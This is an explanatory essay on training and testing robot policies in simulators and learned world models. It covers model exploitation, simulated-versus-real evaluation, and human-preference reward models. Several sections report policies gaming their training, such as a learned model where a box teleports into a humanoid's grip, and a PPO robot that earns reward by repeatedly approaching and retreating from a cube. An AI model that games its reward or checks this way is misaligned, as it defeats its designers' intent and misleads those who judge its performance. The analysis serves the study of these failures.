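World Labs claims that its policies learn complex tasks with "zero real-world training data", but building the simulation still requires recordings of the real robot, its sensors, its surroundings and demonstrations of the task. The company also says that matching reality consistently takes more than a traditional simulator, so its success wouldn't fully support Vedder's preference for traditional ones. The evidence so far is limited. According to Renascence's *World Labs turns one real-world robot task into thousands of simulated variations*, which cites The Decoder, five kinds of robot each ran for an hour without human help, but World Labs hadn't published results from more complex and less controlled settings.

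Sutton and Javed are sceptical of hand-built simulators. In their conversation with Sequoia Capital, they propose the *big world hypothesis*, that the world is massively more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious because the world contains many other agents. Any model of the world must then be a severe approximation, and an agent has to keep learning so that its approximation fits the part of the world it is currently in. Javed gives the example of a drone that navigates by echolocation, like a bat. He argues that nobody could generate useful synthetic data for it until experts had worked out what the data should contain.

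Swift is a good test of this view. Its simulator covered only one drone on one track, yet that was enough for Swift to compete with champions. A simulator only needs to be accurate about the things that affect the task. But Swift's defeats fit Sutton's argument well. Four of its ten losses came from collisions with the other drone. Swift had no information about its opponent, and its training penalised hitting a gate but not another drone. Kaufmann and colleagues also warn that Swift can fail if the lighting changes, while human pilots cope easily.

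Javed's claim that engineers carry feedback from the world into the simulator by hand is largely correct. Hwangbo's team learned from real falls that their motor models were inadequate, then decided what to record and how to use it. Kaufmann's team did the same for aerodynamics and position errors. But they needed little feedback, and software did the fitting. They also didn't need to keep repeating the process. A second round of corrections changed Swift's simulated lap time by only about 0.02 seconds. ANYmal's policies worked for more than three months without retraining, even after the robot gained about 2 kg and a new drive with a spring three times stiffer. Continual learning therefore doesn't seem necessary when the robot and its surroundings change only this much.

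Vedder's prediction is already close to true for walking but is still a forecast for handling objects. The fleet of phone-packing robots shows that real-world practice can also reach very high success rates, and Zhang and Anwar argue for real-world reinforcement learning in this area in *From Generalists to Specialists*. The fairest test would compare simulated and real-world practice on the same tasks, with the same starting policy and budget, but the studies here don't do that.

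Javed objects mainly to simulators that people have to repair, and would rather have agents learn their own simulators from experience and correct them whenever the predictions fail. Engineers would no longer have to make the repairs, but a policy can exploit the errors of a learned simulator too.

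## What goes wrong when a policy trains inside a learned world model?

A learned world model such as DreamDojo can replace a hand-built simulator because it predicts what the camera will show after each command. A separate network, the *reward model*, learns to estimate from an image how well the task is going. Training then needs no robot. It starts from a recorded image. The policy proposes a command, the world model predicts the next image, and the policy responds to that image as if it came from a camera. This repeats for dozens or hundreds of steps, producing a sequence called an *imagined rollout*. The reward model scores the predicted images, and training adjusts the policy to score higher.

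Training in a learned world model favours the actions that the model predicts will work best, even when those predictions are wrong. Suppose a robot has 100 ways of grasping a box. Ninety-nine of them work 60 per cent of the time, as the model predicts. The last one works 5 per cent of the time, but the model predicts 95 per cent. Averaged over all 100 grasps, the predicted success rate is 60.35 per cent and the real rate is 59.45 per cent, so the model looks very accurate. But a policy trained in the model will settle on the last grasp and succeed only 5 per cent of the time on the robot. If the policy had practised on the real robot, a few failures would have steered it away from that grasp.

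*WoVR* (Jiang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives two reasons why such errors grow during training. Each prediction starts from the model's own earlier predictions, so a small error early in a rollout leads to larger ones later. As the policy learns, its actions also become less like those in the recordings that the model learned from.

David Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber gave an early demonstration of the problem in 2018. According to *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), "model exploitation" became the standard term after their paper and a 2019 paper by Michael Janner and colleagues, although a 1996 paper on control had already used "exploiting" in a similar sense.

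### When a model ranks two policies the wrong way round

*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* defines the problem by how a model ranks policies, rather than by how accurate its predictions are. Let J_real(π) be the total reward that a policy π earns on average in reality, and J_model(π) the total it earns in the model. The model is exploitable if there are two policies, π and π′, for which

J_real(π) > J_real(π′) and J_model(π′) > J_model(π)

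Anyone who used the model to choose between these two policies would choose the worse one.

Suppose, for example, that the warehouse gripper earns one point for each step it holds a parcel and nothing more after dropping it. In reality, a gentle grip has a 1 per cent chance of dropping the parcel at each step, and a hard grip never drops it. The model reverses these probabilities, as it might if it had learned from the operators' log, where hard grips looked worse. One policy always grips gently, and another always grips hard.

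Reinforcement learning usually counts later rewards for less, multiplying by a discount factor γ for each step of delay. This gives an *effective horizon* of h = 1/(1 − γ) steps, so γ = 0.9 means looking about 10 steps ahead. A grip that never slips earns h points in total. A grip that slips with probability δ at each step earns

h / (1 + (h − 1)δ)

With δ = 0.01, the totals are:

| Effective horizon | Grip that never slips | Grip that slips | Loss from choosing the wrong grip |
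|---|---|---|---|
| 2 steps | 2.00 | 1.98 | 1% |
| 10 steps | 10.00 | 9.17 | 8% |
| 100 steps | 100.00 | 50.25 | 50% |

Over 100 steps, the model predicts 100 points for the gentle grip and about 50 for the hard grip, but the real totals are the reverse. Yet the model's probabilities for any single step are off by only one percentage point, an error that a test of its next-step predictions could easily miss.

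### Why nearly every imperfect model is exploitable

The definition counts even tiny reversals, so a flawed model is safe under it only if it never reverses the true order of any two policies. The paper sets aside two uninteresting cases, in which all policies earn the same reward or the model ranks every policy correctly, and then examines which other models are safe.

Suppose policy A is better than policy B in reality, but a learned model scores them equally. Unless the model gives every policy the same score, it must also rank some pair of policies in the wrong order, provided the choice includes every *non-stationary* policy, meaning one that can act differently at different times in the same situation. One such policy tosses a weighted coin at the start and then follows one of two plans. Its average score is the weighted average of the two plans' scores, both in reality and in the model.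 If the model scores some third policy C higher than A and B, mixing a little of C into B produces a policy that the model ranks above A. If the model scores C lower, mixing a little of it into A produces a policy that the model ranks below B. In both cases, a small enough amount of C leaves the real order unchanged, so the model ranks the pair in reverse.

Many robot policies are *stationary*, meaning they respond only to the current situation, and the proof for these is harder. A stationary policy is defined by the probability that it takes each action in each situation. Adjusting these probabilities slightly changes the policy's score in reality and in the model. If an adjustment raises one score and lowers the other, the policies before and after it form a reversed pair. In the gripper example, any increase in the probability of a gentle grip has this effect.

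The paper proves that if no adjustment has this effect anywhere within some small region of dial settings, the model must rank all stationary policies in the order of their real scores, including policies far outside the region. This is because a policy's score is a ratio of polynomials in the dial settings, and such functions cannot agree in one region and disagree elsewhere. So a model that misranks any policies misranks some in every such region, however small, including regions where policies are close to the best or nearly always take the same action in a given situation.

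These results show that a reversed pair exists, but not that training will find it or that the reversal will matter. A model could misrank two bad policies and still rank the best policy first. If two policies both score within one point of the best in reality, choosing the worse one loses at most one point. The proofs assume a finite number of situations and actions, and a policy with complete information about the situation, which a robot with one camera doesn't have.

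A short list of policies is a different case, because the list may contain no reversed pair. The paper found no general condition that guarantees this, however, so anyone using a world model to compare a few candidates still has to check its ranking. (A later section covers world models as test environments.)

### How far ahead is it safe to plan?

To separate serious reversals from trivial ones, the paper introduces a tolerance, ε. A model is ε-exploitable if some policy is more than ε points worse than another in reality but more than ε points better in the model. The paper then calculates the longest effective horizon for which this can't happen:

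H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2

Here each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, and δ is the model's worst error on a single step, measured as the largest difference between the predicted and true probabilities of any outcome.

For the gripper, δ is 0.01, so with a tolerance of one point, the safe horizon is (2 + √400)/2 = 11 steps. This matches the earlier formula, which gives the grip that slips 11/1.1 = 10 points over 11 steps, one fewer than the grip that holds. The paper uses an example with the same structure to prove that any longer horizon is unsafe for at least one model with this error.

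Planning further ahead requires a much better model. Cutting δ to 0.001 extends the safe horizon to about 33 steps, and cutting it to 0.0001 extends it to 101. A hundredfold improvement in accuracy extends the horizon only about ninefold, partly because the tolerance stays at one point while the total reward grows. If the tolerance were a fixed share of the total, the safe horizon would grow roughly in proportion to accuracy.

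Even within the safe horizon, the guarantee applies only when two policies' scores in the model differ by a wide margin. A policy that scores slightly higher in the model could still be more than ε worse in reality, though never more than 2ε worse.

A bigger practical problem is that δ is the model's worst error for any action in any situation. If the model is certain of something that never happens in even one situation, δ is 1 and the safe horizon shrinks to 1 + ε, or two steps with a tolerance of one point, no matter how accurate the model is elsewhere. Engineers can't calculate δ for a model that predicts camera images, because they would need to know the true probabilities for every situation and action.

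### The box that jumped into the robot's hand

In *Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL*, Amigo, Khorrambakht and colleagues (2026) describe two predictions of this impossible kind. They wanted a Unitree G1 humanoid to grasp a box by its flexible handle and lift it off a table. They recorded 16.5 hours of "play", in which the robot moved about and handled things without a fixed task, and trained a 1.4-billion-parameter world model on the recordings. The policy had no demonstrations to imitate and learned entirely from imagined rollouts of 64 steps, or 6.4 seconds.

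The policy scored well in the model without learning to grasp. In one rollout, the hand moved into a lifting pose and the box teleported into its grip. In another, the hand stayed some distance away and the box slid towards it. In the recordings, a hand in a lifting pose was probably usually holding a box. If so, the model may have learned that the pose and the held box go together, but not that the hand has to grasp the box first.

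To repair the model, the team ran the exploiting policies on the real robot, where raising an empty hand doesn't lift the box, and recorded what happened. They then fine-tuned the original model on the play data and all the new recordings, and repeated the process. Each of the seven rounds added between 0.19 and 1.00 hours of data, for a total of 4.4 hours. In the examples the team shows, the repaired model no longer predicts that the box will move without contact. The need for seven rounds suggests that fixing one error often left others for the next policy to exploit.

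A human operator also looked for situations that the world model predicted badly, wearing a headset and motion sensors to control the robot inside the model. The team then collected more real data in those situations.

They tested the final policy on the real robot, along with three alternatives:

| Training method | Successes in 10 real attempts |
|---|---|
| The team's method | 8 |
| Behaviour cloning | 7 |
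| PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, in the same world model | 1 |
| The team's method with only a small world model | 0 |

The team's method uses the large model to predict what happens and a much smaller one to calculate how to adjust the policy. The small model only has to be accurate one step at a time, because each step starts from an image generated by the large model. When the small model also generated the rollouts, the resulting policy never succeeded.

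Eight successes in ten attempts is impressive for a policy that had never practised on the robot. But ten attempts are too few to distinguish it from behaviour cloning, and the result is compatible with a true success rate from about 44 to 97 per cent. Amigo and colleagues also report no success rate on the real robot for a policy trained before the repairs, so we can't tell how much the repairs contributed. PPO succeeded only once, so a repaired model isn't enough by itself.

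PPO had a different problem in another of their tasks, where a four-legged robot had to push a cube into a goal. In short episodes, the policy learned to repeatedly approach the cube and back away, collecting a small reward each time. This is closer to *reward hacking*, in which a policy earns a high reward without doing what its designers wanted. A more accurate world model wouldn't have helped, because the robot really could collect small rewards that way. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* proves that any case of model exploitation can be restated as a case of reward hacking, but that some cases of reward hacking can't be restated as model exploitation.

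### Repairing one model with another simulator

*Reinforced Planning with Latent World Models* (Sommer and Schilling, 2026) reports a similar error with a simulated robot arm that had to pick up a cube and move it. The paper's system, RP1, improves a whole plan instead of choosing one action at a time. It starts with a plan of 25 small movements, all set to zero. A world model predicts the result, another network estimates how far the result is from the goal, and RP1 adjusts the plan. RP1 runs this cycle eight times before the arm moves.

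LeWorldModel, one of the two world models Sommer and Schilling used, predicted that the cube would "magically" attach itself to the arm after a missed grasp. A better planner can't fix this, because the plan already works in the model. They instead used a method based on Dyna, which Sutton proposed in 1991. They ran RP1's plans in the test environment, fine-tuned the world model on the results and retrained RP1 in the corrected model. Each round used 3,600 attempts, mixed equally with the original expert data.

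They ran two rounds for each world model and kept whichever did better on separate validation tests:

| World model | Rounds of correction | Success before | Success after | Adjusted score before | Adjusted score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LeWorldModel | 1 | 92.7% | 95.0% | 83.4% | 88.6% |
| PLDM | 2 | 85.3% | 93.3% | 66.6% | 84.8% |

An arm that does nothing passes 56 per cent of these tests, so the adjusted scores measure how much of the remaining 44 per cent RP1 achieved. Sommer and Schilling call these "hard" scores, but they come from the same attempts as the raw rates, and the tasks are no harder. PLDM gained much more, and its validation score rose from 83.25 per cent after one round to 90.33 per cent after two. A second round made almost no difference for LeWorldModel.

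The test environment was also a simulator. Like the materials simulator that Silver and Sutton suggest, it was independent of the learned model's errors but could have errors of its own, which the corrected model would learn. These numbers therefore don't measure how well either world model predicts a real cube.

Collecting this much outside data would also be a problem on a real robot. At ten seconds per attempt, one round of correction would take an arm 10 hours, not counting resets. Although RP1 can learn entirely from recorded data, Sommer and Schilling ran far more attempts than that in simulation, 43,200 for each experimental setting, to choose the best saved version.

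### Shorter rollouts and fresher data

If errors accumulate over a rollout, making rollouts shorter should help. WoVR, a method for training vision-language-action models inside a video world model, starts some rollouts partway through a task, at a point where the original policy typically has trouble, such as just before a grasp. The world model takes the first image of a recorded attempt and the last four images before that point, then predicts what happens next.

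Their measurements show why this could help. They compared predicted and real video using LPIPS, which measures how different two images look (lower is better). The average score was 0.047 for 128-frame rollouts and 0.091 for 512-frame ones. In one example where the real grasp failed, the world model predicted success when it started from the beginning of the task, but predicted the failure when it started near the critical moment.

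Across two sets of simulated tasks, policies trained with these later starting points succeeded 82.5 per cent of the time, a modest gain over the 79.7 per cent achieved without them. Shorter rollouts leave less time for small errors to accumulate, but the model can still make a large error in a single step, such as teleporting a box. The rollouts also have to start from recorded situations, which may not include those that a new policy reaches.

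*Sample-Efficient Learning from Agent Experience* (Gou, Tu and colleagues, 2026) takes the idea to its limit with language models that write software or play text adventures. At each point in a recorded attempt, a model with the whole record in its context proposes a single action, and the rollout stops there. Another copy of the model then learns to choose the same actions without seeing the record. This method needs no world model, so the policy has no model errors to exploit. On 749 programming tasks, it raised the average success rate from 5.3 to 51.4 per cent. But training never shows what the proposed action would have caused.

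WoVR also updates its world model partway through training, using new attempts by the improved policy. Jiang and colleagues tested whether the benefit came from the new policy's behaviour or just from having more data:

| Data for training the world model | Average success rate |
|---|---|
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy | 75.8% |
| 2,500 attempts by the original policy | 77.5% |
| 1,500 attempts by the original policy and 1,000 by the improved one | 82.5% |

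A thousand more attempts by the original policy added 1.7 percentage points, while a thousand by the improved policy added 6.7. The humanoid and RP1 experiments did not include this comparison, but it supports their approach of collecting data with the policy that had trained in the model. The attempts took place in LIBERO, another simulator, so the same caution applies as for RP1.

WoVR improved performance on real robots. Over three tasks with a Franka arm, it raised the average success rate from 51.1 to 80.0 per cent. WMPO, an earlier method that also trains in a world model but does less to limit the model's errors, reached 64.5 per cent. On a less precise AgileX arm, the success rate rose from 15.5 to 28.9 per cent with WoVR and to 18.9 per cent with WMPO. Each figure comes from 90 attempts. The two methods also used different video models, so the difference between them isn't entirely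 due to shorter rollouts and fresher data.

Training in a flawed model can therefore be worthwhile. In LIBERO, policies that began with one demonstration per task succeeded 40.5 per cent of the time. Direct practice on 2,500 attempts raised this to 44.6 per cent. WoVR used the same number of attempts to train and update a world model, and policies trained inside that model reached 69.5 per cent. The comparison favours WoVR because direct practice usually needs far more attempts, but the gap is large.

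### What a model can't reveal about its own errors

As with the simulated cart, more runs in the model wouldn't have exposed the gripper model's mistake, because a gentle grip never slips in that model. On the real arm, a gentle grip has a 1 per cent chance of slipping at each step, and one slip is enough to refute the model. The policy trained in the model always grips gently, so there is a 95 per cent chance of at least one slip within 299 steps, which is about 30 seconds of holding parcels at ten steps a second.

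Engineers sometimes look for errors by having a model predict the same rollout several times, assuming that its predictions will vary more when it is likely to be wrong. Amigo and colleagues tested this for the humanoid by generating eight predictions for each of 64 real recordings that the models hadn't trained on, then comparing the spread of the predictions with their actual error. The ratio of spread to error would be close to 1 if spread were a reliable guide, but it was 0.67 for the large model and 0.28 for the small one. Both models' predictions varied too little given their error, and the mismatch was greater for the small model, which was less accurate.

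A policy's score during training can also be misleading. Before Jiang and colleagues updated their world model, the policy's success rate inside it could keep rising while its success rate in the test environment lagged behind. After the update, the two rates agreed more closely.

A large error in the model takes very little real-world data to detect. If a grasp works 95 per cent of the time in the model but 5 per cent of the time on the robot, two real attempts will probably both fail, which would happen only one time in 400 if the model were right. Small errors take much more data to detect. A team would need about 1,700 attempts with each policy to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference like the one between 92.7 and 95.0 per cent.

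Detecting an error also takes less data than repairing it. The humanoid team's 4.4 hours of new recordings made up about a fifth of their final data. People can help with the correction by judging which predicted videos look impossible (see the section on human judgement). But any repair will probably need repeating, because a policy retrained in the corrected model may reach errors that earlier policies never did. Sommer and Schilling found that their corrections reduced exploitation but didn't eliminate it, and they still can't predict when it will return.

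## How well do simulated tests predict real success?

Engineers can also use a simulator or a world model just to test policies. This is less demanding than training in one, because a policy trained elsewhere hasn't adapted to the model's errors. It could save a lot of work. *GigaWorld-1* (Ma, Wang et al., 2026) cites a real evaluation in which 2,500 attempts took 100 hours of human labour. In *RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye et al., 2026), eight policies made 4,186 attempts inside a world model, which took about 100 hours of computing on H100 chips.

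Researchers find out whether they can trust such a test by running the same policies in the model and on real robots, then comparing the success rates. The real results are a check on the model, as the rangefinder was for the warehouse cart.

### Ranking policies correctly while overstating all of them

Suppose a simulator predicts every real success of a parcel gripper correctly but turns half of the failures into successes. A policy that really succeeds 20 per cent of the time then succeeds 20 + 80/2 = 60 per cent of the time in simulation. Six policies might give these results:

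| Policy | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real success | 20% | 30% | 40% | 50% | 60% | 70% |
| Simulated success | 60% | 65% | 70% | 75% | 80% | 85% |

The usual summary is the *Pearson correlation*, r, which measures how closely the results follow a rising straight line. If s is a policy's real success rate, p is its predicted rate, and a bar marks an average over the policies, then

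r = Σ(s − s̄)(p − p̄) / √[Σ(s − s̄)² × Σ(p − p̄)²]

Here r is exactly 1, the highest possible value, because p always equals 50 + s/2.

*Rank violation* measures how badly the simulator misorders policies. For each policy, researchers find the others that the simulator wrongly ranks above or below it, and take the largest difference in real performance between it and any of them. Rank violation is the average of these differences. In the example it is zero because the simulator ranks all six policies correctly.

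The *mean absolute error* is the average size of the gap between the predicted and real rates, which is 27.5 percentage points in the example. *Bias* is the average gap with its sign kept. Here it is +27.5 points because every prediction is too high.

An engineer can rely on this simulator to choose the best policy, F, but not to judge whether F is good enough to use, because F fails 15 per cent of the time in simulation and 30 per cent of the time in reality.

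The ranking is correct only because the simulator counts the same share of each policy's failures as successes. Suppose policy G succeeds 60 per cent of the time in reality and fails by narrowly missing the parcel, and the simulator counts 80 per cent of those failures as successes. Policy H succeeds 70 per cent of the time and fails by picking the wrong parcel, and the simulator counts only 10 per cent of those failures as successes. The simulated rates are then 92 per cent for G and 73 per cent for H, so G scores much higher even though it is the worse policy.

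### Comparisons with real robots

Four studies from 2026 compare world models with real results. *Beyond Successful Robot Demonstrations* (Tu, Wang and colleagues) tested a model called HF-WM on policies from RoboArena, a benchmark that collects real attempts by general-purpose robot policies. Jeon and colleagues also used RoboArena. *Physical Canvas* (Xing, Zheng and colleagues) used a model that predicts touch-sensor readings as well as images to study tasks that depend on touch, such as unscrewing a bottle cap. *Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* (Wang, Syed and colleagues) used small models that each learned one task from about 600 recordings.

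| World model | Policies | Real trials | Correlation | Error or bias | Who judged success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 | 540 | 0.983 | Average error of 2.4 points, direction not given | GPT-5 for predicted videos, people for real attempts |
| RoboWorld | 8 | Existing RoboArena leaderboard | 0.989 for scores from 0 to 5, 0.901 for success rates | GPT-4o's scores about 1 point too high | GPT-4o for predicted videos |
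| PhysCanvas | 3 | 720 | 0.602 before training on outcomes, 0.885 after | No average in the main text | Human experts for real attempts |
| Interactive World Simulator | 4 types, at several stages of training | 20 per policy on each task | "Strong", with no figure in the text | Slightly too high on 3 of 4 tasks | Task scores, such as the number of clips a rope passes through |

Hand-built and reconstructed simulators have also done well in such comparisons. In 2024, Xuanlin Li and colleagues introduced the rank violation measure along with SIMPLER, a set of simulated copies of real robot set-ups, and reported a strong correlation between simulated and real performance. Kaifeng Zhang and colleagues reported the same in 2025 for simulations of soft objects reconstructed from video. However, Jeon and colleagues point out that somebody has to build or scan each scene before testing can start.

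The similar correlations in the table come from quite different tests. HF-WM received the first image from each real attempt and the commands the policy had issued, then predicted the rest of the video. This seems to have been a replay, in which the policy never responded to the predicted images. The commands may contain clues about what really happened, because a policy that misses a cup may go back and reach for it again. More importantly, a replay can't replace the real trial, because somebody has to run that trial to get the commands.

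Replay may also explain why the error was so small. If a policy that succeeds half of the time made 90 attempts on a robot and 90 independent ones in a perfect simulator, the two success rates would differ by about 6 points on average through chance alone. HF-WM's error was 2.4 points, but it was predicting the results of the same 540 attempts. Wrong predictions can also cancel out in a success rate if the model mistakes one failure for a success and one success for a failure.

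The other three studies ran policies in a *closed loop*, where the policy responds to each predicted image. Engineers need this test for a new policy, but it is harder because an error in one image can change every later command.

### How the scoring affects the correlation

In RoboWorld, the correlation depends heavily on how GPT-4o scores the videos. A policy gets 5 points for completing the task, 3 if the world model breaks down just as the robot touches the right object, and 4 if it breaks down later in the interaction. Jeon and colleagues chose this system so a policy wouldn't lose all credit when, for example, the object vanished from the video.

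Scoring with partial credit ranks policies better than plain success rates do, with a correlation between simulated and real results of 0.989 rather than 0.901. But some of that credit is for reaching the right object without finishing the task. Policies that reach the right object are probably better overall, which would explain the high correlation, but the score is weak evidence of whether a particular grasp would have held. The world model is weakest at contact, because its scenes are usually stable until the robot touches an object, which may then fall apart or change shape.

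The choice of camera matters too. GPT-4o judges success from two fixed cameras and uses the one on the robot's wrist only to spot errors in the world model. When it used all three to judge success, the rank correlation (which compares only the order of the policies) fell from 0.970 to 0.862. Jeon and colleagues compared all these scoring methods on the same eight policies, so a fairer test of the best method would use new policies.

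Xing and colleagues improved PhysCanvas by changing the world model itself. They first trained a small network on real recordings to recognise whether a task was complete. They then used this network to train the world model, penalising it when a predicted image showed the task as complete but the matching real image did not, or the reverse. This raised the average correlation from 0.602 to 0.885.

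Some measures of image quality improved, but one measure of visual difference from the real video rose from 0.097 to 0.132. A model can therefore become better at predicting outcomes without producing more accurate images. Ma and colleagues likewise found, in a benchmark of seven world models, that the most photorealistic models were not the best at testing policies. Their scoring system has a separate grade for videos that look right but end with the wrong result.

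### Why failed grasps often turn into successes

The reported biases are mostly optimistic. The Interactive World Simulator gave slightly high scores on every task except pushing a T-shaped block, and DreamDojo often overestimated success at fruit packing.

Training data is a likely reason that learned models overestimate success. Suppose 98 per cent of the grasps in a model's training recordings succeed, because skilled people performed them. A policy under test then misses a cup by 2 mm, too little to show up clearly in a small image. If the model can't distinguish this from a good grasp, it will probably predict that the cup rises, because that nearly always happened in the recordings. A policy that misses this way 30 per cent of the time could appear to succeed 98 per cent of the time.

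Tu and colleagues found evidence of this problem in all six of the other models they tested. They used a separate network to work out the robot's movements from each predicted video, then compared these with the real commands. Every model followed the commands less accurately when the real attempt had failed. For OSCAR, the best of them, the error was 0.445 on successful attempts and 0.712 on failed ones. They think the models drift towards the successful outcomes in their training data. Tu and colleagues' own model had a similar fault at first. When they changed the commands so that the gripper opened, the predicted video still showed the cup hanging in the air.

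They corrected this without recordings of failures. They altered the commands from successful demonstrations, for instance by reopening the gripper halfway through, and had the model generate four videos for each altered sequence. They then trained the model by rewarding videos that followed the commands and looked physically plausible. On real failed attempts, the model's error in following commands fell from 0.376 to 0.336, while on successful attempts it barely changed.

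This method works around the shortage of failures, but it uses another AI model, Gemini 3.7 Flash, to classify videos as plausible or implausible. If Gemini labels a video plausible when it shows a slipping cup falling in the wrong way, HF-WM can learn that error. Recordings of real failures avoid this problem. About half of the recordings in Ma and colleagues' benchmark are attempts by policies, including failed ones.

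The AI model that scores the videos can make the results even more optimistic. On about 100 of RoboWorld's videos, GPT-4o's scores averaged about one point higher than human scores. It sometimes reported success or near success when almost nothing in the scene had changed. Using Gemini 2.5 Flash instead gave a correlation of 0.944, so the ranking doesn't depend on GPT-4o alone. But a high correlation doesn't rule out generous scoring, because adding one point to every policy's score wouldn't change it.

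### How much can six policies prove?

A high correlation from a handful of policies may be partly luck. The standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert r to another scale,

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

then add and subtract 1.96/√(n − 3), where n is the number of policies, and convert the two ends back. For r = 0.90 and six policies, z is 1.47 and the margin is 1.13, which gives a range from 0.34 to 2.60. Converted back, the 95 per cent interval for the correlation runs from 0.33 to 0.99. At the lower end, the simulated results would account for only about 11 per cent of the variation in real success.

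The same calculation for the published figures gives:

| Result | Policies | Correlation | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| HF-WM | 6 | 0.983 | 0.84 to 0.998 |
| RoboWorld, scores from 0 to 5 | 8 | 0.989 | 0.94 to 0.998 |
| RoboWorld, success rates | 8 | 0.901 | 0.54 to 0.98 |
| Imaginary study | 30 | 0.90 | 0.80 to 0.95 |

HF-WM and RoboWorld are therefore useful for predicting the real success of policies like those tested. But the calculation treats the policies as a random sample, and researchers usually test whichever ones are available. Several versions of the same policy also provide less information than the same number of unrelated policies.

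Testing each policy more times would make the success rates more accurate, but it wouldn't make up for having few policies. Xing and colleagues plot nine results for each task, from three policies each tested in three batches of 20 scenes. With three policies, n − 3 is zero and the formula gives no interval. The nine results aren't independent, so using n = 9 would make the correlation look more certain than it is.

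A high correlation is also easier to achieve when the policies differ widely in ability. Suppose a simulator's predictions have random errors of about 5 percentage points. Their correlation with real success rates would typically be about 0.96 for six policies with real rates from 20 to 70 per cent, but about 0.32 for six policies between 58 and 63 per cent. In Xing and colleagues' other real tests, one policy never succeeded with the test tube or the Rubik's Cube, while another succeeded about half of the time, a difference that even a crude simulator could detect.

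Real trials can't easily rank policies with similar success rates either. With 90 independent attempts each, two policies with success rates near 50 per cent have to differ by about 20 percentage points for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the difference. HF-WM's only ranking error was to predict a tie between two policies that differed by one success in 90, which is far too small a difference to show which policy is better. That gap, averaged over six policies, accounts for its whole rank violation of 0.002.

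### When the comparison isn't with reality

Some studies compare a world model with another simulator, as WoVR does with LIBERO. Tu and colleagues also used LIBERO to test whether HF-WM could help a policy choose among four possible actions. Success rose from 27.8 to 30.0 per cent over 90 tasks. These results help compare methods, but they measure agreement with LIBERO's physics. If LIBERO makes grasps too secure, a world model that copies the mistake will score better than one that predicts real grasps correctly.

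Jeon and colleagues' test of extreme environments has a different weakness, because it compares the simulated results with the original leaderboard and not with real trials in those environments. They edited photographs of RoboArena scenes to look like places such as a mine tunnel, a disaster site and the inside of a spacecraft, then ran the same eight policies from these images. The results had a correlation of 0.970 with the leaderboard, which they take as a sign that the method could test policies before people send robots to such places.

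However, no robot attempted the tasks in any of those places. The leaderboard records how the policies performed in ordinary surroundings, so the comparison shows only that changing the background barely affected the ranking. The result would be the same if the world model ignored dust on the gripper or the absence of gravity. If these conditions did change which policy was best, a correct simulator would have a *lower* correlation with the leaderboard.

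### Which real trials can a simulated test replace?

The evidence supports using world models to narrow down a list of candidates, such as versions of a policy saved at different stages of training. Wang and colleagues recommend their simulator for this. It worked on tasks the model had learned, with starting positions within the range of its training data. A mistake at this stage usually does little harm, because engineers can still test the best few candidates on a robot.

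Simulated tests haven't been shown to replace the final test on a real robot. If a policy fails 2 per cent of the time and the simulator misses half of its failures, the simulated failure rate is 1 per cent. The error is only one percentage point, but the real robot will fail twice as often as expected. (A later section covers how many real trials a safety claim needs.) The studies also provide little evidence about policies trained in the same world model that tests them. Such a policy may have learned to exploit the model's errors, and the test would then count those exploits as successes.

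A small number of real trials can correct a simulator's bias. Suppose a gripper policy succeeds in 80 per cent of 1,000 simulated attempts. Engineers then run it from 50 more starting scenes, once each in the simulator and on the robot. It succeeds 40 times in simulation and 30 times in reality, so the simulator overestimates success by 20 percentage points. Subtracting this from the original 80 per cent gives a corrected estimate of 60 per cent. Apurva Badithela and colleagues proposed a method of this kind in 2025.

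The number of real trials saved depends on how well the simulator predicts individual attempts. If it wrongly predicted success in 10 of those 50 scenes and was right in the rest, the corrected estimate has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points, compared with about 14 for the 50 real trials alone. Reaching 11 points with only real trials would take about 71 of them, so in this example more than 1,000 simulated attempts save the engineers 21 real ones.

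## Can human judgement replace measured outcomes?

In many of the robot experiments described so far, a person watched each real attempt and decided whether it had succeeded. Perhaps people can also judge proposals, so that nobody has to carry them out. Researchers call both kinds of judgement "human feedback", but a judgement of a proposal doesn't depend on what happens afterwards.

Suppose the warehouse gripper starts handling boxes of pears. An experienced packer looks at the planned grip and thinks it will be fine. An operator watches the lift and records whether the box fell, or reads its weight from a scale. A customer eats one of the pears and reports that it was bruised. If the grip damages pears in a way the packer has never come across, the customer's report will reflect that damage, but the packer's opinion won't.

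The packer's opinion is what Silver and Sutton call prejudgement. The customer's report is a grounded reward, like a report that a cake tasted good or a headache has gone. The operator also reports a real consequence, and the operator's eye serves as one more sensor between the event and the record.

Silver and Sutton include "likes" in their list of grounded signals, but a like can be either a report of an effect or a prediction. Someone who likes a joke is reporting the effect it had on them, whereas someone who likes advice about headache tablets before taking one is predicting that the advice will help.

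### Turning comparisons into a score

A person can't rate every movement of a robot that practises for thousands of hours. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues therefore trained a *reward model*, a network that predicts which behaviour people will prefer. Their software showed a person two clips, each one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game. The person chose the better clip, the reward model learned from the choice, and the policy trained to earn a higher score from the reward model. The cycle then repeated with clips of the new behaviour.

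If the reward model gives the two clips total scores of r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will choose A with probability

P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the predicted probability that a person will choose A is 73 per cent. If the person chooses B, training lowers A's score and raises B's. About 700 comparisons, each taking three to five seconds, were enough for the simulated robots to do nearly as well as robots trained on the task's true reward.

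These people judged what a robot had done, although only in a simulator. Chatbot developers use much the same method, known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), but their raters usually compare two answers without acting on either. A rater who reads a poem has experienced the result that matters, but one who chooses between two sets of instructions for repairing a brake does so before knowing whether either works.

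### Why more optimisation can lower quality

The policy learns to get high scores from the reward model, which is reliable mainly for behaviour like that in the comparisons. If the longer of two answers was usually better, the reward model may keep scoring longer answers higher even when the extra length no longer helps. This resembles model exploitation, except that the error is in the score and not in a prediction of what will happen.

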